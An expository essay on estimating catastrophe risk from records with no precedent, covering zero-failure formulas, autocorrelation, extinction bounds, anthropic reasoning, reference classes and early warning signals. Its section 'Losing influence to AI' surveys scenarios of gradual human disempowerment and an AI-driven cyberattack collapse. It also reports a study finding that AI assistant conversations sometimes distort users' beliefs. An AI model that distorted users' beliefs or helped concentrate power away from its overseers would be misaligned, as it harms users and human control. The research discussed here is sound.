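For the next patient, Laplace's rule gives 1/169, or about 0.6%. Winkler and colleagues object that its starting assumption gives the risk a 50% chance of being above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. They start instead from the old agent's record. If the expected risk is 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.75%, the estimate after 167 cases without an event is 0.022%, about 27 times lower than Laplace's. The starting assumption makes such a large difference here because the data contain no events, whereas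 in many statistical problems it hardly matters once there are plenty of data.

Global civilisation has not collapsed in the roughly eighty years since the end of the Second World War. If an analyst treats each year as a trial, the record consists of about eighty trials with no failures. *Estimation from Zero‐Failure Data* (Bailey, 1997) gives a formula for estimating the probability of failure from such a record, and *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011) gives a similar one.

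| Method | Formula | Yearly probability after 80 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/n | 3.8% |
| Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2) | 1.2% |
| Quigley and Revie | 1/(2.5n) | 0.5% |
| Bailey | 1/(3n) | 0.4% |

If the yearly probability stayed constant, the top figure would mean a 98% chance of collapse within a century and the bottom one a 34% chance. Eighty years without a collapse are also compatible with a risk close to zero, so they rule out very few values for the risk over a century.

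Choosing the highest figure can be incautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Estimating the rate of false positives with the rule of three put her chance of having the disorder at only about 2%, while using the best estimate of that rate, which was lower, put it at about 5%. Officials who overestimate the rate of false alarms could likewise dismiss a real first alarm from a famine-warning system as a mistake.

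### When the danger grows during the quiet years

Like the simple formulas for yearly risk, both rules assume independent trials and a constant p. These assumptions are reasonable for 167 unrelated patients. A gradual process is more like one patient who takes a slightly larger dose every day, and the assumptions would not be reasonable in that case.

Suppose the damage to a society's soil and water starts at 40 units and rises by 1 unit a year. The society will collapse when the damage reaches an unknown level, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 units. After 70 years without a collapse, the damage stands at 110, so the collapse level must be between 110 and 120. The next unit of damage covers a tenth of that range, so the chance of collapse in the next year is 10%. Laplace's rule gives 1/72, or about 1.4%.

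| Quiet years so far | Damage | Laplace's rule | Rule of three | True chance next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 4.5% | 15% | 0% |
| 40 | 80 | 2.4% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 60 | 100 | 1.6% | 5% | 5% |
| 70 | 110 | 1.4% | 4.3% | 10% |
| 75 | 115 | 1.3% | 4% | 20% |
| 79 | 119 | 1.2% | 3.8% | 100% |

Both rules give a lower estimate after each quiet year, but from the fortieth year onwards the real danger rises each year. After 60 years even the supposed upper bound is too low. One in four such societies would get through 70 years without collapsing, so this result wouldn't be unusual.

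The years without a collapse show that the society can take more damage than anyone could previously have been sure of. The expected collapse level rises from 100 units after 40 years to 115 after 70. But the damage has risen faster, so the expected margin has shrunk from 20 units to 5.

The 10% depends on knowing that collapse comes by 120 units of damage. If it could come anywhere from 80 to 200 units, the chance after 70 quiet years would be 1 in 90, or 1.1%, and Laplace's rule would be roughly right. If the damage stopped rising at 110, the chance would be zero, since the society has already withstood that much. The record of quiet years is the same in all three cases, so a researcher can tell them apart only by measuring the damage and finding out how much of it a society can bear.

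### A hundred years that count as five

Slow processes also violate the assumption that observations are independent. A country with low grain stocks this year will probably have low stocks next year, because farmers rarely refill the granaries in one harvest. Statisticians call this resemblance between successive values autocorrelation and measure it with a number r, which is 0 when each year is unrelated to the last. If r is 0.9, a typical departure from the average shrinks by only a tenth each year, so about half of it is left after seven years.

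Autocorrelated values partly repeat one another, so a long series of them contains less information than it seems to. For the simplest kind of autocorrelation, where each year depends directly only on the year before, the effective sample size for estimating the average is about:

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With 100 yearly values and a correlation of r = 0.9 between successive years, the effective sample size is 100 × 0.1/1.9, or about 5. A century of grain stocks gives about as much information on their average level as five independent years would. If stocks typically vary by 10 points around their average, an analyst who ignored autocorrelation would report a standard error of 1 point, when the real one is more than 4. The analyst usually has to estimate r from the same hundred values, and estimates from short series tend to be too low.

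The formula applies to averages, so 5 can't just replace 100 in the rule of three. Autocorrelation affects a record of zero events differently, by making dangerous years cluster. Suppose each century is equally likely to be calm, with no risk of collapse, or strained, with a 20% risk every year. A society that has just gone a century without collapse can be almost certain that the century was calm, but its hundred quiet years amount to only one observation of a century. The next century still has an even chance of being strained, so the risk in its first year is 10%, more than three times the upper bound from the rule of three.

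### Two hundred thousand years of survival

A much longer record might help, such as the human species' record of survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The record covers every natural hazard, including those nobody has discovered. Adding up the probabilities of listed hazards would leave some out, because no such list could be complete.

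They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They then looked for rates that would make humanity's survival very improbable. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year would have given them only a 10% chance of lasting this long, and a rate of 1 in 14,000 would have given them about one chance in a million. Older starting points give stricter bounds:

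| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that gives a 10% chance of survival | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The rule of three uses the same reasoning and would give 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. With so many years, every figure in the table is small, so the choice between a 95% bound and a far stricter one matters much less than it did for eighty years of modern civilisation.

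Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked these bounds against other evidence. Fossil estimates put the extinction rate of mammal species at no more than about 1.8 per million years, well within the bounds. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. Only the evidence on volcanoes seems to conflict with the bounds. A recent estimate has supereruptions happening every 17,000 years on average, which is well above the 1-in-87,000 bound but below the 1-in-14,000 one. If the stricter bound is right, most of these eruptions cannot have been capable of wiping out humans. Humans did survive the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, one of the largest in two million years, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived both before and after it.

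A constant rate is a strong assumption, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the same calculation still bounds the average rate over the whole period if the rate varied. An average is little help with new dangers. Suppose the risk of extinction was zero until a century ago and has been 0.1% a year ever since. The average over 200,000 years is then 1 in 2 million a year, well within the bounds, although the present risk is 2,000 times the average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to risks that have stayed constant or declined, and exclude nuclear weapons and human-caused climate change.

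### Does deep history make natural risks negligible?

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that little can be learned from humanity's long survival about the danger that natural hazards pose to modern civilisation. Baum first grants that the risk has been constant. Bailey's formula, applied to 200,000 years of survival, then gives a yearly extinction probability of about 2 in a million, or 0.2% per millennium. Baum goes on to question that assumption.

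Natural hazards have probably been more or less constant throughout human history. Asteroids strike about as often as they did 100,000 years ago, and it would be a strange coincidence if they became more frequent just as people began to build cities. But human societies have changed, and so has the damage a hazard can do to them. In 1859 a large solar storm, now called the Carrington event, disrupted telegraph systems. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years, so between 400 and 2,000 of them have probably hit the Earth since humans appeared. Nearly all of them did no harm because there were no power grids, pipelines or satellites to damage, so their record is no evidence that the next one will be harmless.

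This step is sound, but it contradicts Snyder-Beattie and colleagues less than it may seem to, because they had already excluded risks that have grown. They also point out that the bound still has some use for such risks. Anyone who believes that a natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14. Baum would agree that modern conditions cause much of the danger, and therefore suggests that researchers might abandon the distinction between natural and human-made risks.

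Baum then considers collapse as well as extinction. Civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old, and the present global one is far younger. Earlier humans had no civilisation to lose, so they could have lived through many asteroid impacts that would have destroyed one. In Baum's analysis, how much this matters depends on whether survivors would rebuild. If they nearly always would, a collapse does little lasting harm compared with extinction. Baum leaves that question open. The answer does not affect a definition of global catastrophe that counts deaths, such as Morrison's.

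Researchers can be certain that humans never went extinct, but they can't be certain that deep history contains no global catastrophe under this definition. Baum notes that an ancient disease could have wiped out an isolated population and left no clear archaeological trace. A slow decline 60,000 years ago that killed a quarter of all humans over several centuries might be just as hard to find.

Baum then goes through the natural hazards one at a time:

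- **Stellar explosions** are the only known natural hazard that humans could do nothing to survive. They threaten the Earth about once in 300 million years, so the argument from deep history works for them.
- **Pandemics** that kill at least 0.1% of humanity have an estimated chance of 1.6% per year. Travel and dense cities spread disease faster than in the past, although medicine offers new protection.
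- **Asteroids** too small to cause a global disaster could still be mistaken for a nuclear attack. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space caused some kind of military reaction.
- **Ice ages** are the slowest hazard on the list. Humans have come through only one or two full cycles of glaciation and warming, and civilisation has come through none. Greenhouse gases have probably postponed the next glaciation by at least 30,000 years.

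The geological record gives good estimates of P1, the probability of an initial event, for several hazards. But it gives almost no information about P2, the probability that the event does catastrophic harm, for a world of eight billion people who depend on trade and electricity. Baum shows that P2 could be high. But COVID-19 killed more than 0.1% of humanity without threatening collapse, and Baum acknowledges that existing studies of solar storms do not suggest they would cause collapse either, though nobody has studied that question directly. Baum therefore concludes only that some natural risks may be large, and the survey supports this modest conclusion better than an alarming one. The human population is also larger and more widely spread than it used to be, which may have made extinction less likely even if collapse has become more likely.

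A long record without a slow, complex catastrophe gives little reassurance that one won't happen, because conditions were different in the past. Early humans lived through large changes of climate, but they did not have to feed billions of people from fixed farmland while the climate changed.

### The anthropic shadow

Survival records may also be biased because people can only observe a history in which humanity survived. If humanity had gone extinct 50,000 years ago, no one would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this bias, called an observation selection effect, makes people underestimate the risk of the worst disasters. Their title refers to the part of possible history that observers cannot see because it would have prevented their existence.

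Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a supereruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of a thousand such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with anyone left to study the rocks, only 50, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. That is 5.5 times lower than the true probability of 50%. The deadlier the event, the larger this factor becomes. For events that nobody could survive, they conclude that historical frequencies deserve no confidence.

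The effect would not apply to every hazard. Astronomers can estimate the danger from exploding stars by looking at other galaxies, where an explosion would not have killed the observers. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a way to avoid the bias even for events that would destroy the Earth without warning. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests the events are rare.

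Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far the bias could affect their own bounds. If humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, anyone able to date fossils was bound to find a long history. They argue that high extinction rates would still have shortened that history, because the few species that survived to develop science would have done so unusually early. In their simplest model, the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly observers normally arise. Only a model in which science takes almost exactly 200,000 years, with almost no chance of arriving earlier, would make the record worthless. They consider this model implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

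Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the correction entirely. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, regardless of whether they could have had other evidence. Suppose Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, and both know the full history of eruptions on Earth. Jill would be alive even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she can use the observed frequency as an estimate without the correction. Jack has the same facts about the eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason why he should reach a different answer.

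The calculation by Ćirković and colleagues is correct, but it answers a different question. It gives the frequency that survivors would see if they already knew the true probability. Someone who wants to estimate the probability must also take into account how unlikely survival would have been. Suppose the rocks show two eruptions in 22 periods of a million years, and humanity's ancestors had a 10% chance of surviving each one. Compare a true probability of 50% per period with one of 9%:

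- Survival through all 22 periods is about 79,000 times more likely if the probability is 9%.
- Among worlds that survive, a record of exactly two eruptions is about 15 times more likely if the probability is 50%.

Dividing the first number by the second shows that the whole record favours 9% by about 5,000 to 1. The observed frequency, 2 in 22, is also 9%. Ćirković and colleagues considered only the second effect. Thomas similarly criticises Snyder-Beattie and colleagues for assuming that observers exist before asking what a long history adds. When Thomas includes the existence of observers as evidence, the bounds are the same as their original ones.

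The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends the simple frequency estimate, though its author was extremely uncertain. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, objects more broadly that the same problem arises for any set of things that has gone through an uncertain selection, not just observers. A historian who studies only societies that left written records faces it too.

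Thomas's case against the shadow is strong but not conclusive. Thomas assumes that Jill should treat the chance of an eruption as she would treat the chance of heads on a coin, even though eruptions affect how many people ever live. Some philosophers think the number of observers in a world should affect how likely we consider that world to be, and Thomas acknowledges that this is controversial.

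The dispute matters less for slow catastrophes that fall short of extinction. For an event with a 10% chance of happening and a 95% chance that humanity survives it, the formula that Ćirković and colleagues use implies that the historical frequency is too low by a factor of only 1.05. The factor would be larger if one counted only worlds that still had scientists, since a collapse in 1950 might have left many people alive but nobody writing about risk. Even then, correcting for the shadow would only improve an estimate of how dangerous the years since 1950 have been on average, but a society whose soil, water and climate have changed since then needs an estimate for the years ahead.

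## What can stand in for a precedent when there is none?

An insurer estimates the chance that a house will burn down from how often similar houses have burned. Those houses are a reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to give a frequency for a new one. To estimate the risk to today's global civilisation in the same way, an analyst must first decide what it resembles.

One could treat it as a very large state, a group of countries, an economy or the population of one species. Samuel Arbesman's ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average. The State Failure Task Force, a US government-funded research group, found fewer than 20 cases between 1955 and 1998 in which a country's central authority collapsed for several years, or at most about one for every 300 years of a country's existence. The economists Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 14 rich countries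 between 1870 and 2008 and found that each had a banking crisis about every 25 years. Mammal species die out at a rate of up to 1.8 per million years. If these rates stayed constant, they would give very different risks for the next century:

| Reference class | Event | Yearly rate | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich economies | A banking crisis | 4% | 98% |
| Ancient empires | The empire ends | 0.45% | 37% |
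| Modern countries | Central authority collapses | 0.33% | 28% |
| Mammal species | Extinction | 0.00018% | 0.018% |

The highest figure is more than 5,000 times the lowest. An analyst could reasonably drop banking crises, because civilisation has survived many of them, and extinctions, because people could outlive their civilisation. But the end of an empire and the failure of one country's government are not worldwide collapses either. No amount of data on how often empires ended can show whether global civilisation belongs in the same class as empires.

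### Why the choice of class matters

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century John Venn considered the chance that a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis would live to sixty-one. The answer depends on whether one counts him among Englishmen, among fifty-year-olds or among people with tuberculosis, and he belongs to all three groups.

The problem is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency within a class, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the other main interpretations. If probability is a degree of belief constrained only by consistency, someone may hold any belief about collapse that is consistent with their other beliefs, and the theory doesn't help them choose one. If their beliefs must also follow observed frequencies, the theory has to specify which frequencies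 to use.

Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of collapse can then be 37% given that something is an ancient empire and 28% given that it is a modern country, without contradiction. Neither figure has to be the one true probability, but an analyst still has to choose which to rely on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection in medicine. Calling a patient's probability a degree of belief doesn't resolve the doctor's main difficulty, which is deciding what objective considerations should shape that belief.

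The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended estimating a probability from the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For a patient who smokes, that might be smokers of the same age and sex. For global civilisation, narrowing the class from all states to industrial states leaves fewer cases, and narrowing it further to worldwide industrial civilisations leaves only one, which has not collapsed.

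*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem across a large set of predictions, although they cannot solve it for a single one. If two models disagree about thousands of patients, a hospital can see what happens to those patients and correct the worse model, but nobody can do this for a civilisation that has no counterparts.

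### Is the modern world too different?

Baum (2018) argues in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* that past collapses give some insight into today's danger but cannot show how large it is. The Akkadian Empire and Egypt's Old Kingdom, which fell more than 4,000 years ago, were regional societies. Today's civilisation differs in its scale, tightly connected global networks, science and technology, and population of several billion.

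These differences could make collapse more or less likely. Trade lets one region feed another after a disaster, but when companies keep few spare parts or supplies, one failure can spread around the world. Science might let people produce food without sunlight, using the energy in fossil fuels or wood, but only if they develop the methods in time. Estimates of the smallest isolated human population that could survive for many generations range from 150 to 40,000, so a population of billions is far from extinction. But if the whole world collapsed, no unaffected region could send help. Nobody knows the combined effect of these differences, so an analyst can't tell whether to adjust the historical rate up or down.

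Other scholars put more weight on what societies have in common. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials, laws and irrigation works. Early additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually the society has few reserves left for a crisis, and its members have little reason to hold it together. Tainter found this pattern in the western Roman Empire and among the Classic Maya, and he expected it in industrial societies too.

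The best evidence that such patterns carry over is probably a forecast by Peter Turchin. Drawing largely on farming societies, he had theorized that falling living standards and growing competition for elite positions cause political instability. In 2010 he predicted that instability would rise in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, and protests and riots did become more common. This is some support for the theory, but it is only one forecast, and it concerned unrest, which many countries have had for a decade without collapsing.

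The two views are compatible. Institutions may keep failing for the same reasons while trade and technology change how often they fail and what happens afterwards. Even Tainter did not expect the old pattern to repeat unchanged. He thought that a modern country could no longer collapse alone, because another power would support it or take it over, and that the next collapse would therefore be global.

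### When does a finding carry over?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has studied why a policy that works in one place may fail in another. In one of her examples, a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave mothers advice about feeding their children, and malnutrition fell. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved much less. One explanation is that in many of the Bangladeshi families men did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled the food, so the mothers could not act on the advice. Cartwright concludes that a result carries over only if the cause plays the same role in the new place and the other factors it needs are present.

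The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can calculate an effect in a new setting from data about an old one. In the simplest case, the formula is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

P refers to the old setting and P\* to the new one. The cause is x, the outcome is y, and z is a characteristic whose distribution differs between the settings. The term do(x) means that the cause is set to x, not just observed along with whatever usually accompanies it. The sum is over all values of z.

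In the invented drought example, a drought brought down 30% of societies with weak institutions and 4% of those with strong ones. If 80% of past societies had weak institutions, the overall rate in the past would have been 24.8% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 4%). If only 25% of modern societies have weak institutions, the rate today would be 10.5% (0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 4%).

This calculation is correct only if past and present differ in no relevant way except the share of weak institutions. The old data must also include every kind of society that exists in the new setting. Modern societies, unlike ancient ones, depend on electricity. To account for this, the formula would need the collapse rate during a drought among societies that depend on electricity, which ancient records can't supply. Most of the differences Baum lists are of this kind.

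### Climates without a modern match

Ecologists have faced the same problem and have been able to check how much it matters. Pollen in lake sediments shows that between roughly 17,000 and 12,000 years ago, spruce grew alongside ash, elm and hornbeam in parts of what is now the American Midwest, in mixtures that exist nowhere today. Researchers identify such "no-analog" communities by comparing a fossil sample with thousands of modern ones and measuring how much it differs from the closest match.

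John Williams and Stephen Jackson linked these forests to climates that also have no modern match, in which summer and winter differed more than they do now. A climate can be new even if no single part of it is unusual. Its summers may be like those of one modern region and its winters like those of another, while no modern region has both. Similarly, historians can find past societies with long-distance trade, large populations or rapid technological change, but none with all three on today's scale.

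Ecologists often forecast where a tree will grow by fitting a model to the climates where it grows now. In 2012 Samuel Veloz and colleagues tested such models against the pollen record. Some trees typical of the vanished forests, including ash and elm, had grown in climates where they do not grow today, and models based on one period did poorly at predicting their range in the other. Ecologists found these errors because they could compare the forecasts with fossil pollen. They will need similar forecasts again, since Williams and colleagues estimated in 2007 that, if emissions were high, 12% to 39% of the world's land could have a climate by 2100 that exists nowhere today.

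### Analogues, separate links and simulations

A partial analogue is a past case that shares some important features with the catastrophe being studied. For example, states at the end of the Bronze Age depended on one another's trade, and COVID-19 showed how quickly disruption can spread through modern supply chains. Such cases can reveal mechanisms that nobody had thought of, but they don't test whether the differences between the past case and the one being studied would have changed the outcome.

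It is also easy to pick an analogue that suits one's expectations. A pessimist can choose the collapse at the end of the Bronze Age, while an optimist can choose the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's population within about five years, though most of its kingdoms survived. Ecologists can calculate how closely two pollen samples match, but historians have no agreed way to measure how similar two societies are.

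Researchers can also divide a possible catastrophe into steps and study each one separately. Baum cites a study which found that smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could reduce major crop yields by 10% to 50%. Existing food stocks would feed the world for an estimated four to seven months. Under present conditions, crops now fed to livestock could also provide enough calories for four billion people. This evidence is useful and doesn't require a past global famine, but it doesn't show whether governments would share the food.

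The main weakness of multiplying the chances of each step in a catastrophe is that a step may work differently once the earlier steps have happened. If there is a 20% chance that several grain exporters lose their harvests in the same year, a 50% chance that the others then stop exporting, and a 10% chance that governments across a whole region then fall, the full sequence has a 1% chance. But if the 10% comes from earlier price rises, it reflects times when hungry countries could still buy grain somewhere and borrow to pay for it. If the chance is 40% when they can do neither, the full sequence has a 4% chance. Nobody can measure that 40% until the whole sequence occurs. The method also leaves out any route to catastrophe that researchers have not listed.

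A simulation can include conditions that have never occurred together, but its equations may stop being accurate outside the conditions in which researchers tested them. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model called World3, which links population, food, industry, resources and pollution. In several of its scenarios, industrial output and population grow into the twenty-first century and then fall sharply. In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared later versions of these scenarios with real data. Pollution causes a collapse in one of the scenarios that fitted best, while new technology prevents it in another. Both could fit because the scenarios had barely begun to diverge.

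A simulation deserves more trust if it has already predicted something new. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, James Hansen and colleagues used a climate model to forecast that the world would cool by about half a degree, and it did. This gives some support to models of nuclear winter, which also simulate the effects of particles that block sunlight. It doesn't test what would happen with far more particles, or with soot, which absorbs sunlight and can rise higher as it warms. Simulations of society have no comparable success, in which modellers forecast the worldwide effects of a large disturbance and saw the forecast confirmed within a couple of years.

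### Losing influence to AI

Researchers have used all three substitutes to study whether people could gradually lose their influence over society to artificial intelligence (AI). Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt, large-scale catastrophe, with her accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms build up until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment. An AI-driven cyberattack triggers the collapse by cutting off electricity on three continents, and market crashes, riots and wars follow.

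In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that needs no trigger. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and states to replace people, who will then lose much of their power to strike, bargain or protest. Losing power in one area makes people lose more in the others, because companies can use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually people might be unable to regain control, even if no AI system tried to seize it.

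Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society that could do without human labour. Past regimes could be brutal, but they needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Their nearest analogue is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to its taxpayers. But oil states still need people to run them, and Norway has remained a democracy with a large oil income. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests the "Flash Crash" of May 2010 as an analogue, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from US share values within minutes. Traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms before the crash, but prices recovered within half an hour, so we can learn little from it about permanent loss.

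Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that somebody would still own the companies and the machines. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, most people might lose power, but a small group would gain it. Davidson therefore thinks the most convincing versions of the argument are about concentrated power or misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend). He adds that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged. In an earlier discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors argued that even AI systems that faithfully represented each person might fail to stop an arms race that harmed everyone. The co-author was not certain, and said it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter.

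Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit for including only feedback that makes the danger worse, arguing that societies usually debate new technologies and sometimes resist them, so a steady slide without serious opposition is unlikely. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. But their explanation is also untested, and Jedlička's historical examples show only that people have redirected technologies when employers and armies still needed people.

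Two studies from 2026 measure possible early steps in the process. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI classifiers to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or in which the user handed over important personal decisions. A severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

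In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had AI models rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks and weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries. They estimate that AI agents could do at least part of the work in tasks that make up 35.2% of working time, but all of the work in tasks that make up only 2.5%. These estimates measure what the technology can do, not how much work employers have handed over to it.

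Neither study measures people's influence over governments or companies. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct indicators, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but concede that there are few outside reference points for judging them. Even a large loss of influence would not establish the catastrophe they fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A country could delegate most of its office work to AI and still elect a government that reversed the policy.

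*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate when the loss would become irreversible. It assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year, a figure based on research into organisations that outsource work and people who rely on AI. At that rate, capacity halves in about eight years. The paper also tests rates from 3%, which would halve capacity in about 23 years, to 15%, which would halve it in about four. Varying the rate shows how much the result depends on it, but doesn't test whether a government loses the ability to govern in the same way that a company forgets how to do work it has outsourced.

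## Can a gradual catastrophe be recognised while it is under way?

If institutions lost 8% of their capacity every year, nobody would know unless someone kept measuring it. The measurements would also vary randomly for other reasons, which can hide a real decline for decades. Even when the measurements are good, people may not recognise a decline, because their idea of what is normal may shift as their surroundings change.

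### How long a trend takes to stand out

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, calculated how many years of monthly measurements scientists need before they can tell a steady trend from noise. They were mainly interested in ozone and ultraviolet radiation, but the formula works for other regular measurements too. Let w be the change per year, s the typical size of the random variation from month to month, and r the autocorrelation, or how closely each month's variation resembles the last. After n years, the standard error of the estimated trend is about:

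(s / n^(3/2)) × √((1 + r)/(1 − r))

By convention, scientists accept a trend as real if the estimate is more than two standard errors from zero. The estimate itself varies, so for a 90% chance of passing this test the true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors from zero. Setting w equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for n gives:

n = [(3.3 s/w) × √((1 + r)/(1 − r))]^(2/3)

If s is 1 and w is 0.05, detection takes about 16 years when the months are unrelated and about 26 years when r is 0.6. Autocorrelation causes a delay because a run of bad months looks like the start of a decline. Slower trends take longer still:

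| Trend per year (s = 1) | Years needed, r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| 0.025 | 26 | 32 | 41 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 59 | 76 | 99 |
| 0.005 | 76 | 93 | 120 | 157 |

Less damage has built up by the time scientists can detect a slow trend than by the time they can detect a fast one. With an autocorrelation (r) of 0.6, a trend of 0.05 a year has produced a total change of 1.3 when it becomes detectable, while a trend of 0.005 a year has produced only 0.6. But detecting the slower trend takes 120 years of consistent measurements, and few records are that long. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, a new instrument, a moved station or a volcanic eruption can shift the readings suddenly and lengthen the wait by 50% or more. Many measurements relevant to slow catastrophes, such as harvests and tax revenue, are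 also yearly rather than monthly. With the same noise and no autocorrelation, detection takes about 2.3 times as long with yearly readings, so a trend that monthly readings would reveal in 16 years would take 37.

Even the length of the wait is hard to predict. For an ozone record from Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years. If scientists had only two years of data to estimate r, the 95% range would be about 9 to 20 years.

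These figures also assume that someone chose the right indicator at the start. An analyst who tests a hundred unrelated indicators of a society's health will find about five "significant" trends even if nothing is changing. Ignoring autocorrelation produces more false trends. For example, a dry decade in Syria's rainfall record could be mistaken for a lasting change.

### Slower recovery as a warning

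A decline that scientists have detected may still level off harmlessly, so they also want to know whether the system is approaching a tipping point, a level of pressure past which it moves to another state largely through its own dynamics. One proposed sign is critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. The Cascade Institute compares this to a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl more slowly as the bowl gets shallower.

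Nobody can give an ocean or a society a standard push and time its recovery. But weather, prices and politics disturb such systems constantly, and the effects appear in their records. In the simplest model, a fraction r of each year's departure from normal is left a year later, and new random shocks add to it. The autocorrelation is then r, and the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread, is:

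v/(1 − r²)

Here v is the variance of the yearly shocks. Half of a disturbance fades within a year when r is 0.5, but this takes 13.5 years when r is 0.95. The variance is then nearly eight times as large, although the shocks are no stronger. Rising autocorrelation and rising variance are therefore the two standard early warning signals. The variance is also harder to measure near the tipping point, because each year adds less information when the years are strongly autocorrelated.

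Researchers have found such signals before several large past changes. In 2008 Vasilis Dakos and colleagues looked for slowing down before eight ancient climate shifts. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes their result for the end of the ice-free "greenhouse" Earth, about 34 million years ago, as an excellent prediction. In 2021 Marten Scheffer and colleagues used tree rings in old timbers to work out how much the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest built each year, and found that recovery slowed before several of the great upheavals in Pueblo history.

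*Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* describes another kind of warning, in which the climate of a region in Africa began to flicker between wet and dry more than a thousand years before a lasting shift to drier conditions. The flickers were extreme events that lasted 20 to 80 years and came at fairly regular intervals. The series is clear in a sediment core, but someone living at the time might have experienced only one long drought or none.

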